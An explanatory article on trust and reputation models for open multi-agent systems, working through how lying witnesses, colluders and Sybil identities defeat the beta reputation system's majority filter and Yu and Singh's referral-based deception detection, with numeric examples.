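# Trust and Reputation Among Autonomous Agents, and How They Fail When a Participant Lies

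## How agents judge strangers, and what a lying witness can do

Software agents use trust and reputation models to decide whom to rely on. These models matter most in open multi-agent systems, such as electronic marketplaces, peer-to-peer networks and web services, where autonomous agents have different owners and anyone may join or leave. An agent in such a system often needs a job done by another agent it has never dealt with. A trust model turns the agent's evidence into a number, and the agent goes ahead if the number is high enough. Much of that evidence comes from third parties, who may lie.

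The asking agent (papers often say "truster") must decide whether to trust the rated agent (often "trustee"). A witness is an agent that reports on the rated agent. Its report, called testimony, is usually a count of good and bad outcomes or a score.

*Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) describes several problems with open multi-agent systems. Each owner pursues its own interest, so it makes sense to design an agent to maximise its own gain. Agents that offer the same service differ in speed and quality. And because agents can come and go, one can sell poor goods, leave as soon as the buyer pays, and rejoin under a new identity with a clean record.

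### Why contracts and a central authority are not enough

People who do business with strangers rely partly on signatures, courts and regulators, and software agents can use some of the same protections. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011), in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems*, explain the limits of these protections. Cryptography can establish who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether the message is true. A central authority can watch the agents and punish forbidden actions, but everyone must accept that authority, and it can check only whether an action was allowed, forbidden or obligatory. It cannot judge the quality of a translation, for example, because a mediocre one breaks no rule and quality depends on what the customer wanted the translation for.

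Contracts have a different weakness, which is that many jobs are too small for one, such as carrying a single piece of furniture to the door. Where a contract does exist, it binds even a party that signed in bad faith, as Marsh (1994) notes in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling. Marsh also imagined an enforcer, an agent that would register contracts and fine or ostracise whoever broke them, but conceded that in a large, scattered society it could act only as a back-stop for agents with a grievance. By then the job has failed, and the culprit may have left.

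Another option is to design the rules of interaction so that honesty is each agent's best strategy. Ramchurn and colleagues call the result system-level trust, and say it complements the judgement of individual agents because such rules have drawbacks. In voting, for instance, some constraints that force voters to tell the truth make the computation intractable. In many cases, therefore, an agent still has to decide for itself whether trusting a stranger is worth the risk.

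### Trust, reputation and two kinds of evidence

Trust is one agent's own estimate of how likely another is to do what it has agreed to do. Reputation is an estimate of an agent's reliability based on what others report about it. Ramchurn and colleagues draw much the same distinction, with trust coming from direct dealings and reputation from other agents, though they do so for convenience in comparing models. Their own definition of trust also requires that the other party have an opportunity to gain by defecting.

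Pinyol and Sabater-Mir do not accept this vocabulary. For them, trust implies a decision to rely on someone, so a model that outputs only a score is not a trust model. In their example, one agent has a trust value of 0.6 and full reliability, and another has 0.8 but a reliability of only 0.4. The scores alone do not determine which one the asking agent should choose. A more recent proposal, *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (2025), measures trust by behaviour, as how often an agent forgoes the effort of checking its partner. Its trust-based strategies verify the partner's moves until they have confirmed enough cooperative rounds, then check only occasionally. These definitions disagree less than they seem to once the agent applies a hiring threshold, because the threshold turns an estimate into a decision.

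The estimate rests on two kinds of evidence. The first is direct experience, which is what the asking agent has seen in its own dealings. No witness can falsify it, but the asking agent suffers the harm of every bad discovery itself and needs a fair number of dealings before the figures mean much. Ramchurn and colleagues cite simulations by Sen and Dutta in which liars who worked together prospered precisely when there were few interactions and many unconditional helpers.

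Testimony lets an agent learn from other agents' losses before its first deal with a stranger, when judging the stranger matters most. But the agent must also judge the witnesses, and it may know no more about them than about the stranger.

### From Marsh's formula to the first liars

Marsh's thesis was among the first attempts to make trust something a program could calculate. Marsh observed that researchers at the time generally assumed agents were cooperative and trustworthy, and that neither assumption would hold outside the laboratory. Trust in the thesis ranges from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh excluded +1, arguing that blind trust involves no consideration of the other party and so is not trust.

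The calculation has two steps. Agent *x* first works out its trust in *y* for a particular situation α by multiplying the utility of the situation, its importance, and a general estimate of *y* drawn from past dealings:

$$T_x(y,\alpha) = U_x(\alpha) \times I_x(\alpha) \times \widehat{T_x(y)}$$

It then compares the result with a cooperation threshold, which is the perceived risk divided by the sum of *y*'s perceived competence and the general estimate, all multiplied by importance. If utility is 0.9 and both importance and the general estimate are 0.8, situational trust is 0.576. With a perceived risk of 0.5 and a perceived competence of 0.8, the threshold is 0.25, so *x* cooperates. Marsh acknowledged that negative values cause problems, because the values for a harmful situation and a distrusted partner multiply to a positive number.

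Marsh also considered what happens when *z* has never met *x* but knows *y*, who has. The suggested rule multiplies *y*'s trust in *x* by *z*'s trust in *y*, so if those are 0.9 and 0.8, *z* starts with a trust of 0.72 in *x*. This rule already counts a report for less when its source is doubtful, but it gives *z* no way to notice that *y* has misreported. It also has the same problem with signs. If *z* distrusts *y* at −0.5 and *y* reports −0.6 for *x*, the product is +0.3, although Marsh had stipulated that *z* should never trust *x* more than it trusts *y*.

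The reputation systems that followed mostly assumed that witnesses told the truth. In the version of eBay's system that Pinyol and Sabater-Mir describe, each buyer rated a seller +1, 0 or −1 and the site published the sum. Old ratings never expired, so a seller with a high score could start behaving badly without immediately affecting it. Ramchurn and colleagues add that buyers inflated the sum when they did not report bad experiences. Sporas, which Zacharia introduced in 1999, used only recent ratings and changed high reputations more slowly than low ones, but it also made no allowance for false ratings.

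Pinyol and Sabater-Mir grade models by how much dishonesty they allow for. Level 0 models allow for none, level 1 models allow for bias or concealment but not outright lies, and level 2 models allow for lies. They present two such classifications, one following Sabater and Sierra and one by Balke and colleagues. Both put eBay and Sporas at level 0, but they disagree on several other models, including Yu and Singh's referral model, which is at level 0 in one and level 2 in the other. Ramchurn and colleagues support the lower grade for Yu and Singh's early work, saying it assumes all witnesses are totally trustworthy. A survey's grade is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles lying witnesses.

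The first direct studies of deceit came at about the same time. In *Using Trust for Detecting Deceitful Agents in Artificial Societies*, Schillo, Funk and Rovatsos (2000) argued that what they called the benevolence assumption was hazardous in open systems. They measured honesty by comparing what a partner announced with what it then did. If *A* has seen *B* keep its word *h* times in *n* dealings, *A*'s trust in *B* is *h/n*, so eight kept promises in ten give 0.8. *A* can also question witnesses, who report individual results instead of a summary. An earlier workshop version, *Who can you trust* (1999), notes that witnesses may have motives of their own and may try to deceive others about what they saw. The model therefore learns how likely each witness is to lie over repeated interactions.

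Sen and Sajja (2002), in *Robustness of Reputation-based Trust*, took a simpler route that needs no history at all. Some agents in their simulations want processing jobs done, and the providers are either good or poor. A known share of the witnesses, at most half, are liars who invert every answer, calling good providers poor and poor ones good. The asking agent polls *q* witnesses at random and goes with the majority. The only question is how large *q* must be for honest witnesses to make up a majority of the sample with a chosen probability *g*. With *N* witnesses, *l* of them liars, it is the smallest *q* for which

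$$\sum_{i=\lfloor q/2 \rfloor+1}^{q} \frac{\binom{N-l}{i}\binom{l}{q-i}}{\binom{N}{q}} \ge g$$

Each term is the chance of drawing exactly *i* honest witnesses. If 10 of 40 witnesses lie, drawing three is enough for an 80% guarantee, but a 95% guarantee requires nine.

In Sen and Sajja's runs with 40 agents and a 95% guarantee, performance held steady until there were about 16 liars and then declined. It also suffered when the asking agent underestimated the number of liars, a serious problem in practice because no one publishes that number in an open system. The liars in these experiments were also crude, lying to everyone about everyone, every time.

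### What an insider can do

An insider is a legitimate participant that uses its standing as a witness or team member to mislead the others. It doesn't need to break into anything, because the system asks for its testimony. One motive, according to Ramchurn and colleagues, is that a witness looks more reliable by comparison when it discredits its competitors.

- *Bad-mouthing* is false negative testimony about a good agent.
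- *Ballot stuffing* is false positive testimony about a bad agent, typically an accomplice.
- In *collusion*, several witnesses agree on the same lie, so that each appears to confirm the others.
- *Camouflage* means giving honest testimony for a time in order to be believed when lying later. Experimenters have since used it to defeat several well-known models.
- In a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as many identities and gets many votes, a danger wherever a new identity costs little.
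- *Whitewashing* means dropping a damaged identity and returning under a new one.

Only bad-mouthing and ballot stuffing are lies about the rated agent. The rest make such lies more believable or spare the liar the consequences.

Marsh foresaw an attack closely related to camouflage, in which an agent that knows how the formula works behaves well until its trust is high and then cheats. Marsh suggested that trust should fall drastically after a betrayal and that the news should circulate quickly, so that one victim's loss protects everybody else. That works against a cheating provider, but it also lets an insider spread false accusations, because the circulated news is testimony.

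### Two ways to check a testimony

An agent that asks for testimony can check it against other testimonies or against what later happens. Sen and Sajja's majority vote compares testimonies, so an agent can use it on its first day in the system, before it has a record of anyone. The vote fails when liars outnumber honest witnesses or coordinate well. It can also penalise an honest witness whose experience was unusual, because honest witnesses sometimes disagree. In Sen and Sajja's simulations, even truthful agents observe the same provider's work with some noise.

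The other check takes time, because the asking agent must hire, see how the job turns out, and compare the result with each witness's prediction. It then sets a witness weight, which is how much it lets that witness's testimony count. This can work even when most witnesses lie, but a liar can build up weight through camouflage, by testifying accurately at first, and a new asking agent has no outcomes to go by.

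This second check also tends to catch ballot stuffing more easily than bad-mouthing. When false praise leads the asking agent to hire a bad provider, the job tends to fail, and the agent then gives less weight to the witnesses who praised the provider. But if bad-mouthing keeps the agent from hiring a provider, the job that would have disproved the slander never takes place, unless the agent sometimes takes a chance on a provider with poor reports or learns of the provider's work elsewhere.

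### Agent A, agent B and four witnesses

In a simple example, agent B succeeds in 80% of its jobs. Agent A has never dealt with B, doesn't know its success rate, and will hire B only if it estimates that rate to be above 70%. Four witnesses have each seen B do ten jobs. W1, W2 and W3 are honest, but the fourth, L, is an insider who wants B to lose the work.

| Witness | Saw (good, bad) | Reports (good, bad) | Reported success rate |
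|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | (8, 2) | (8, 2) | 0.8 |
| W2 | (7, 3) | (7, 3) | 0.7 |
| W3 | (9, 1) | (9, 1) | 0.9 |
| L | (8, 2) | (2, 8) | 0.2 |

If A simply adds up the reports, it counts 26 good jobs out of 40, or 0.65, and turns B away. Without L's report, the figure would be 24 out of 30, or 0.8. One liar in four is enough to change A's decision, and a milder lie would also have worked. If L had reported (4, 6), the total would have been 28 out of 40, or 0.70, which is still not above the bar.

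A majority vote does better, but how much better depends on the question. The witnesses vote three to one that B succeeds more often than not. They split two to two on whether B's success rate exceeds 0.7, because W2 honestly saw a rate of exactly 0.7. Such bad luck is common, since about a third of honest witnesses with ten observations would report seven or fewer successes if B's jobs are independent.

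L's report, by contrast, would be very unlikely if it were honest. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would have two or fewer successes in only about one of every 13,000 sets of ten jobs. But A can't make that calculation without knowing B's true success rate, which is what it is trying to find out. A has only four testimonies on which to decide whether to hire B, and nothing marks L's as the false one.

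## The beta reputation system and its majority filter

Adding up the four reports on B gave A a success rate of 0.65. A proportion doesn't show how much evidence it is based on, since one good job out of one gives the same score as a hundred out of a hundred. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) replaced the proportion with a probability distribution, which represents both the estimate and how certain it is. Two years later, Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska used the same distribution to decide which witnesses to exclude.

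### From counts to a score

Suppose a provider has some unknown chance *p* of doing a job well, and observers have counted *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones. The beta distribution gives the plausibility of each possible value of *p* in the light of those counts:

$$f(p \mid \alpha,\beta) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\alpha)\,\Gamma(\beta)}\; p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}, \qquad \alpha = r+1,\; \beta = s+1$$

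The fraction in front uses the gamma function, an extension of the factorial, and only scales the curve so that the area under it is 1. The rest is the product of *r* factors of *p* and *s* factors of 1 − *p*, which is the chance of seeing those outcomes in a given order. With no observations the curve is flat. Good outcomes shift it to the right and bad ones to the left, and it narrows as the counts grow.

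The provider's score is the expected value of this distribution:

$$E(p) = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

In effect, everyone starts with one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad one. A newcomer scores 0.5, a provider with one good job and no bad ones scores 0.67, and a provider with a hundred good jobs and no bad ones scores 0.99. For seven good jobs and one bad one, Jøsang and Ismail get 0.8. They call this the most likely value, but it is the average; the most likely value is 7/8.

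The system combines witnesses' reports by adding their counts. The order does not matter, but the reports must be independent, because the system would count an experience twice if two witnesses reported it. W1, W2 and W3 together report 24 good jobs and 6 bad, so B scores 25/32, or 0.78. Adding L's report brings the counts to 26 and 14 and the score to 27/42, or 0.64, so A turns B down. Plain addition gave almost the same score. The beta formula makes a difference when evidence is scarce, but it does not protect against a lie.

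Feedback in this system need not be all good or all bad. A customer can give a single value *v* between −1 and 1, and the system converts it to counts with a weight *w*:

$$r = \frac{w(1+v)}{2}, \qquad s = \frac{w(1-v)}{2}$$

Jøsang and Ismail suggest tying *w* to the transaction price, so that trivial sales cannot dominate a reputation. They recount a fraud of the kind this might hinder, in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales beforehand.

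### Forgetting old ratings and discounting doubtful witnesses

A provider can change, so Jøsang and Ismail let old feedback fade. Each new report multiplies everything already in the total by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. After *n* reports the good count is

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda^{\,n-i}\, r_i$$

and the bad count follows the same rule. At λ = 1 the system forgets nothing, and at λ = 0 only the latest report counts. In one of their examples a provider does 25 good jobs and then 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the score needs all 25 failures to fall back to 0.5. With λ = 0.9 it drops below 0.5 at the seventh.

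With λ = 0.9, forgetting keeps even a flawless provider from scoring above 0.92, because the system never retains more than about ten jobs' worth of evidence. Forgetting also makes the order of reports matter, which a liar can exploit. If the four reports on B reach A one after another, B scores 0.67 when L reports first and 0.62 when L reports last.

The 2002 system also has a defence against doubtful witnesses, which is to shrink each report according to the reputation of whoever gave it. If a witness has its own record of $r_w$ good and $s_w$ bad outcomes, its report (*r*, *s*) becomes

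$$r' = \frac{2\,r_w\,r}{(s_w+2)(r+s+2)+2\,r_w}, \qquad s' = \frac{2\,r_w\,s}{(s_w+2)(r+s+2)+2\,r_w}$$

A witness with no record has no influence. But the record comes from ratings the witness earned as a trader, and an insider may trade honestly while lying about competitors. If all four witnesses have records of (8, 2), every report shrinks to a quarter of its size. L's (2, 8) becomes (0.5, 2), the total is (6.5, 3.5), and B scores 0.63, slightly worse than before. Jøsang and Ismail also assume that every agent is authenticated and cannot change its identity, so they do not address Sybil attacks or whitewashing.

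### How the filter removes L

Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska (2004), in *Filtering Out Unfair Ratings in Bayesian Reputation Systems*, added a test that needs no record of the witness. It checks whether the pooled score is a believable success rate given what this one witness reported. The test has four steps.

1. Pool all the reports and compute the provider's score.
2. For each witness, draw the beta distribution of that witness's report alone, and find the points below which 1% and 99% of its area lie.
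3. Drop every witness whose range between those two points does not contain the pooled score.
4. Recompute the score from the remaining reports and repeat until nobody drops out.

For A's four witnesses the ranges are as follows.

| Witness | Report (good, bad) | 1% point | 99% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | (8, 2) | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| W2 | (7, 3) | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| W3 | (9, 1) | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| L | (2, 8) | 0.04 | 0.57 |

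The pooled score of 0.64 lies inside the ranges of W1, W2 and W3 but outside L's, so the filter drops L. The score returns to 0.78, which lies inside all three remaining ranges, so the procedure stops and A hires B. The filter's main advantage over a vote is that it tolerates honest witnesses who had bad luck. W2's honest report of 0.7 split the majority vote two to two, but the filter keeps W2 because ten observations are too few to make 0.7 inconsistent with 0.78.

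### What two accomplices do to it

If L brings one accomplice, who also reports (2, 8), honest witnesses still outnumber liars three to two. The total is (28, 22) and the score is 29/52, or 0.56, just inside the liars' range, which ends at 0.57. The filter therefore drops nobody, and A turns B down. The defence can fail even when most witnesses are honest, because two false reports out of five pull the pooled score close enough to the liars' reports that the filter accepts them.

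With a second accomplice the liars draw level at three against three, and the filter starts to work for them.

| Round | Reports in the pool | Total (good, bad) | Score | The filter drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W1, W2, W3 and three liars | (30, 30) | 31/62 = 0.500 | W3, whose range starts at 0.530 |
| 2 | W1, W2 and three liars | (21, 29) | 22/52 = 0.423 | W1, whose range starts at 0.428 |
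| 3 | W2 and three liars | (13, 27) | 14/42 = 0.333 | W2, whose range starts at 0.340 |
| 4 | three liars | (6, 24) | 7/32 = 0.219 | nobody |

Without the filter, A's estimate would have been 0.50. With it, the estimate ends at 0.22, and all the remaining witnesses are liars. The margins in rounds 2 and 3 are thin, but B would have lost the job no matter when the process stopped.

The filter measures each report against a score made from the same reports, so enough lies move the score and make the honest witnesses the outliers. The filter first removes W3, which happened to see B on a good run. This pulls the score down towards the liars, which puts W1 out of range, and so on. The liars also have the advantage of agreeing perfectly, whereas honest witnesses' reports vary around the truth by chance.

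If both camps are unanimous, the filter can also fail by discarding every witness. Three witnesses who report (10, 0) and three who report (0, 10) give a pooled score of 0.5, which lies outside all six ranges. The filter removes all six witnesses in the first round and leaves A with the newcomer's score of 0.5.

The filter also requires most ratings, rather than most witnesses, to be honest, and a single witness can supply as many ratings as it likes if nobody checks. Sen and Sajja's vote would count that witness only once. If L alone reports that it has seen B do 1,000 jobs, 800 of them badly, the pooled score falls to 0.22, which is below the range of every honest witness and well inside L's own. The filter then drops all three honest witnesses at once, and A ends with a score of 0.20.

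### The filter in a simulated marketplace

In *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen ran the filter in a simulated marketplace of 90 buyers and six sellers over 60 days. Two sellers were always honest, two cheated in 25% of their sales and two in 50%. Buyers rated sellers after each purchase, and between 20% and 80% of the buyers rated dishonestly. The experimenters scored how well each method picked out the dishonest buyers, with +1 for perfect detection, 0 for guessing and −1 for getting everything wrong.

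The filter's score was close to 0 when half the buyers lied, and far worse when most did. A longer run of 120 days with 50% liars showed that the filter was labelling everybody dishonest, as in the case of the two unanimous camps. The share of liars it missed approached zero, but the share of honest buyers it accused approached one.

The filter can also reject honest good ratings. A flawless seller with 500 good ratings and no bad ones scores 501/502, or 0.998. The range for a buyer who has given the seller only one good rating ends at 0.995, and even with three it ends below 0.998. The filter therefore treats buyers who agree with everyone else as liars, because they have bought too little for their range to reach the seller's score. In runs with 20% liars, these errors began after 20 to 40 days, and they were more frequent when buyers bought and rated more.

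With 30% liars, the filter clearly beat TRAVOS in the first ten days but fell behind it after day 30. TRAVOS judges witnesses by their past accuracy, and it had little data on that at first.

The size of these differences is somewhat uncertain. Zhang and colleagues were testing a method of their own, which came out best, and they tuned both it and TRAVOS for best performance while running the filter at what they took to be its recommended settings. They also give the lower bound as 0.1 in their text and 0.01 in their illustration of the method. A 10% bound makes the filter discard favourable reports much more readily. In A's original case, with L as the only liar, it would discard W3 along with L. But the collapse at 50% does not depend on this, since it follows from the arithmetic.

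### An earlier filter that caught only praise

The majority filter improved on cluster filtering, which Dellarocas (2000) proposed in *Immunizing Online Reputation Reporting Systems Against Unfair Ratings and Discriminatory Behavior*. Cluster filtering first selects witnesses whose past ratings of other sellers resemble the asking agent's own. It then splits their ratings of the seller in question into a lower and a higher group, discards the higher group as ballot stuffing, and averages the lower one.

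This works against false praise but not against slander. If A applied the splitting step to its four reports, the lower group would contain only L's 0.2 and the higher group would contain 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so A would discard the three honest reports and believe the liar. Dellarocas meant to prevent bad-mouthing with a marketplace that conceals the parties' identities from each other, so that a buyer cannot tell which seller it would be slandering. Ballot stuffing would still be possible, since a seller and its accomplice can arrange a signal to recognize each other. Concealment does not help A, because L knows whom it is reporting on. Whitby and colleagues' filter at least treats reports that are too low and too high alike.

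### Is disagreement a reason to discard a report?

Muller, Liu and Zhang (2015), in *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations*, object to any method that ignores a report or gives it less weight because it deviates from other reports or from one's own experience. They trace this practice, which they call endogenous discounting, to Whitby and colleagues' filter, and argue that it is confirmation bias because it rejects evidence for not fitting the current view.

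Their simulation shows how the filter can fail without any conspiracy. Each recommender is right half the time, and otherwise picks one of nine wrong values at random. The filter processes recommendations in order and rejects any that the evidence so far makes less than 5% likely. On average, the first two recommendations agree on the same wrong value in one run out of 36. The filter then tends to reject correct recommendations as implausible, and the error grows exponentially as more arrive.

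Filtering out correct recommendations had a limited practical effect. Over 10,000 simulated decisions, an agent that filtered recommendations rejected correct ones in 15% to 20% of cases. When it was compared with an agent that kept all ten recommendations, the two chose differently in fewer than 10% of cases. The filtering agent earned somewhat less than the one that kept everything and much more than one that ignored recommendations. The agent that kept everything also knew that each recommender was right exactly half the time, which an agent in an open system would not know.

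Muller and colleagues accept that a deviant report is more likely to be a lie, but they hold that a correct calculation already takes this into account if it allows from the start that each witness may be a liar. Suppose A applies this to the reports about B, assuming that each witness is honest with probability 0.75 and that a liar is equally likely to report any number of successes from 0 to 10. The four original reports are then about 73 times as likely if B's success rate is 0.8 as if it is 0.2. L's report carries little weight, even though A has kept every witness.

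If L has its two accomplices, the six reports are about 1.6 times as likely at 0.2 as at 0.8. The liars still have the advantage, but A's evidence now weakly supports both values, which describes its position more fairly than a score of 0.22 that leaves out all dissenting reports.

This calculation assumes that the liars act independently, and so does Muller and colleagues' main proof. They concede that the proof fails when witnesses collude. They argue, without proving it, that members of a coalition will make their reports agree, so a filter that favours common reports becomes less effective as the coalition grows. They also grant that the majority filter was better than no filter for the beta system, which otherwise treats every report as honest.

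The approach remains in use. *Reputation system*, in the documentation for Openfabric, a platform for trading AI services, describes a Bayesian rating system with a statistical filter for "ensuring the exclusion of unfair ratings". A filter like Whitby and colleagues' cannot ensure that unless honest ratings clearly outnumber dishonest ones.

The filter compares each report only with other reports on the same provider and keeps no record of whose reports it has rejected. Even if it rejects L's report on one provider, L's testimony counts in full again when A asks about another.

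## Yu and Singh: finding deceptive witnesses through referrals

Yu and Singh's *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management* (2003), published a year before the majority filter, proposed a model in which agents do remember witnesses. Each agent keeps a weight for every witness it has consulted and lowers that weight when the witness's testimony proves wrong. The model also covers how A finds W1, W2, W3 and L, which the example of A and B has so far left out.

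An earlier version of the method found witnesses in the same way but believed all of them. Yu and Singh (2002) conceded in *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management* that it relied on having enough honest agents to outweigh the malicious ones.

### Finding witnesses by referral

No central directory lists who has dealt with whom. In Yu and Singh's simulations, each agent knows at most 16 others, its acquaintances, and picks up to four of them as neighbours. It takes its questions to these neighbours and recommends them to other agents. It judges acquaintances on the quality of their own service and how useful their referrals are, and it changes its neighbours from time to time.

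When agent A wants to know about agent B, it asks its neighbours. Those that have dealt with B are witnesses and send back their testimony, while the others name a few of their own neighbours, and A decides whether to contact them. A chain of referrals ends when it reaches a witness, when an agent has neither testimony nor referrals to give, or after six links.

All referrals come back to A, so A knows who recommended each witness. A 2004 follow-up by Yu, Singh and Sycara, *Developing Trust in Large-Scale Peer-to-Peer Systems*, contrasts this with broadcasting, where every agent forwards the question to all its neighbours. Broadcasting hides the witnesses' identities, so the asking agent cannot tell who recommended a liar.

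Agents may pass on only what they have seen for themselves. If W2 had blended L's lie about B into its own opinion, A would receive the lie from L and again, diluted, from W2, and would treat the two reports as independent evidence. The first-hand rule prevents this as long as witnesses obey it, but A cannot check that they do.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Yu and Singh's witnesses rate an agent with three numbers that add up to 1: belief *b* that the agent is trustworthy, disbelief *d*, and uncertainty *u*, which supports neither side. The ratings are based on Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence.

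A witness calculates these numbers by rating each of its last ten dealings from 0 to 1 and comparing the ratings with two thresholds, 0.1 and 0.5 in the experiments. Belief is the share of ratings at or above the upper threshold, disbelief is the share at or below the lower one, and uncertainty is the rest. If a good job rates 1 and a bad one 0, W1's record of (8, 2) becomes *b* = 0.8, *d* = 0.2 and *u* = 0, and L's false report of (2, 8) becomes *b* = 0.2, *d* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.

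An agent that nobody has dealt with has *u* = 1, which distinguishes it from an agent with a bad reputation. Yu and Singh rejected a Bayesian approach partly because, they said, it must represent ignorance as equal odds. That objection applies to the beta system's score, which is 0.5 for both a newcomer and a provider with 50 good and 50 bad jobs, but the beta distribution itself is much wider for the newcomer.

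Uncertainty in Yu and Singh's model comes mainly from middling service and is a poor measure of how much evidence there is. Under the 2002 rules, a witness whose only evidence is one good job reports a belief of 1. Later evidence-based models address this by measuring certainty from the evidence itself.

### Combining testimonies with Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule merges two testimonies into one:

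$$b = \frac{b_1b_2+b_1u_2+u_1b_2}{1-K}, \qquad d = \frac{d_1d_2+d_1u_2+u_1d_2}{1-K}, \qquad u = \frac{u_1u_2}{1-K}$$

Here $K = b_1d_2 + d_1b_2$ measures how much the two witnesses contradict each other. The rule discards this part and rescales the rest. In Yu and Singh's 2002 example, one witness has a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2, and the other has 0.9 and 0.1, so the combined belief is 0.72 + 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.98.

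Shafer (2016), one of the theory's founders, illustrates the reasoning in *Probability judgement* by imagining two friends, each reliable with probability 0.9, who both report that a limb has fallen on his car. The report is baseless only if both are unreliable, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so his belief that a limb fell is 0.99. If the friends contradict each other, they cannot both be reliable. The remaining possibilities are that only the first is reliable (0.09), only the second is (0.09), or neither is (0.01). Rescaled to sum to 1, these probabilities become 9/19, 9/19 and 1/19.

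Multiplying the chances in this way is valid only if the witnesses are independent. Shafer warns that two people who both report hearing a burglar may both have heard a dog. Accomplices who agree on a story aren't independent either.

In A's case no witness reports any uncertainty, so the rule multiplies the four beliefs together, multiplies the four disbeliefs together, and rescales the two products to sum to 1. The products are 0.1008 and 0.0048, which makes A's belief in B 0.95. If A requires a belief above 0.7, it hires B. With one accomplice for L, the belief is 0.84 and A still hires B, although the majority filter failed in this case. With two accomplices, the belief drops to 0.57, below the threshold.

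This robustness comes partly from the rule turning agreement into near-certainty. The three honest witnesses alone, whose average is 0.8, produce a belief of 0.99, although B fails one job in five. Ten honest witnesses who each report (6, 4) would produce a belief of 0.98, so A would hire a provider whose success rate is well below A's bar. A wants to know how often B succeeds, but the belief measures how strongly the evidence points one way.

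An extreme lie also does much more damage than a moderate one. If L reports ten failures out of ten, its belief is 0, and so is the product of all the beliefs. A single witness at full weight can therefore veto B, no matter how many honest witnesses disagree. If another witness reports ten successes out of ten, the two reports contradict each other completely and the rule gives no answer.

### Three ways to lie

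Yu and Singh model a liar as an agent that distorts every rating *x* by a fixed formula, with an exaggeration coefficient α between 0 and 1.

| Kind of lie | Rating given | True rating 0.8, α = 0.1 | True rating 0.8, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | $1 - x$ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Exaggerated positive | $\alpha + x - \alpha x$ | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Exaggerated negative | $x - \alpha x/(1-\alpha)$ | 0.71 | 0.46 |

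Complementary liars, or inverters, behave like the liars in Sen and Sajja's simulations. L's report is complementary, since it turns (8, 2) into (2, 8). The third formula works only for α up to 0.5, because above that it gives negative ratings.

Exaggeration at α = 0.1, the setting in Yu and Singh's main experiment, is a very mild lie. If a witness distorts its ratings before sorting them, a rating of 0.8 becomes 0.71 and still counts towards belief, so its testimony is often the same as an honest witness's.

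### How a liar loses weight

Every witness starts with a weight of 1. Before combining a testimony, A multiplies its belief and disbelief by the witness's weight and moves whatever they lose into uncertainty. After dealing with B, A compares each witness's testimony with its own rating of B, ρ. To do so it first converts the testimony into a probability by adding the whole of the uncertainty to both belief and disbelief, then rescaling so that the two sum to 1:

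$$\text{prob} = \frac{b+u}{1+u}$$

It then multiplies the witness's weight by a factor

$$\theta = 1-(1-\beta)\,|\text{prob}-\rho|$$

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how severe the penalty is. With β = 0.5 the factor is 1 − |prob − ρ|/2. The method adapts the weighted majority algorithm, an existing technique for combining predictions from a pool of advisers.

Suppose A rates B at 0.8, and L tells the same lie each time A consults it about a provider as good as B. The first time, L's testimony implies a rating of 0.2, which is 0.6 too low, so A reduces L's weight to 0.70. The second time, A discounts the report to *b* = 0.14, *d* = 0.56 and *u* = 0.30, which converts to 0.34. The measured error is now smaller, so A cuts L's weight by less. The table also follows W2, which honestly reports 0.7 each time.

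| Consultation | L: probability | L: factor | L: new weight | W2: probability | W2: factor | W2: new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The discounting works as long as A catches the liars. If the weights of L and both its accomplices had fallen to 0.43 while the honest witnesses kept full weight, A's belief in B would be 0.97 instead of 0.57. Catching a liar once ends its veto, because discounting adds uncertainty to its testimony, which can then no longer reduce the product to 0.

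W2's column shows a defect: its report is only slightly off, but it loses more weight each time because A measures the error on the discounted testimony. As a witness's weight shrinks, its testimony turns into uncertainty and its probability drifts towards 0.5, which is wrong for a provider rated 0.8. The factor applied to the weight approaches 0.85 for liars and honest witnesses alike, so at low weights the model no longer separates them. Yu and Singh first define the conversion for the undiscounted testimony, but their update formula uses the discounted one. With the undiscounted version, L's weight would fall faster, to 0.34 after three lies, and W2's would be 0.86.

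Either way, a witness's weight can never rise, because the factor that multiplies it is at most 1. A witness that was inaccurate because the few jobs it saw were unrepresentative cannot regain weight by being accurate later. Camouflage is also pointless, since every witness starts at the maximum weight and cannot gain more by testifying honestly. But the same starting weight means that a newcomer's first lie counts in full.

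### What the simulations found

Yu and Singh tested the model with 100 agents. Ten were inverters, ten exaggerated upwards, ten exaggerated downwards, and the other 70 were honest. In each cycle, a randomly chosen agent sent a query, followed referrals, possibly dealt with the agent it was asking about, and then adjusted its weights. Every 500 cycles, ten chosen agents estimated the trustworthiness of all the others, and Yu and Singh recorded how far these estimates were from the true ratings.

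The average error fell from 0.31 at the start to about 0.17 after 5,000 cycles, and was below 0.05 after 8,000. The inverters' average weight fell to about 0.2 by cycle 5,000, while honest witnesses' weights hardly changed. With 100 agents taking turns at random, 5,000 cycles is about 50 queries per agent, so each agent had to make many queries before its estimates were good.

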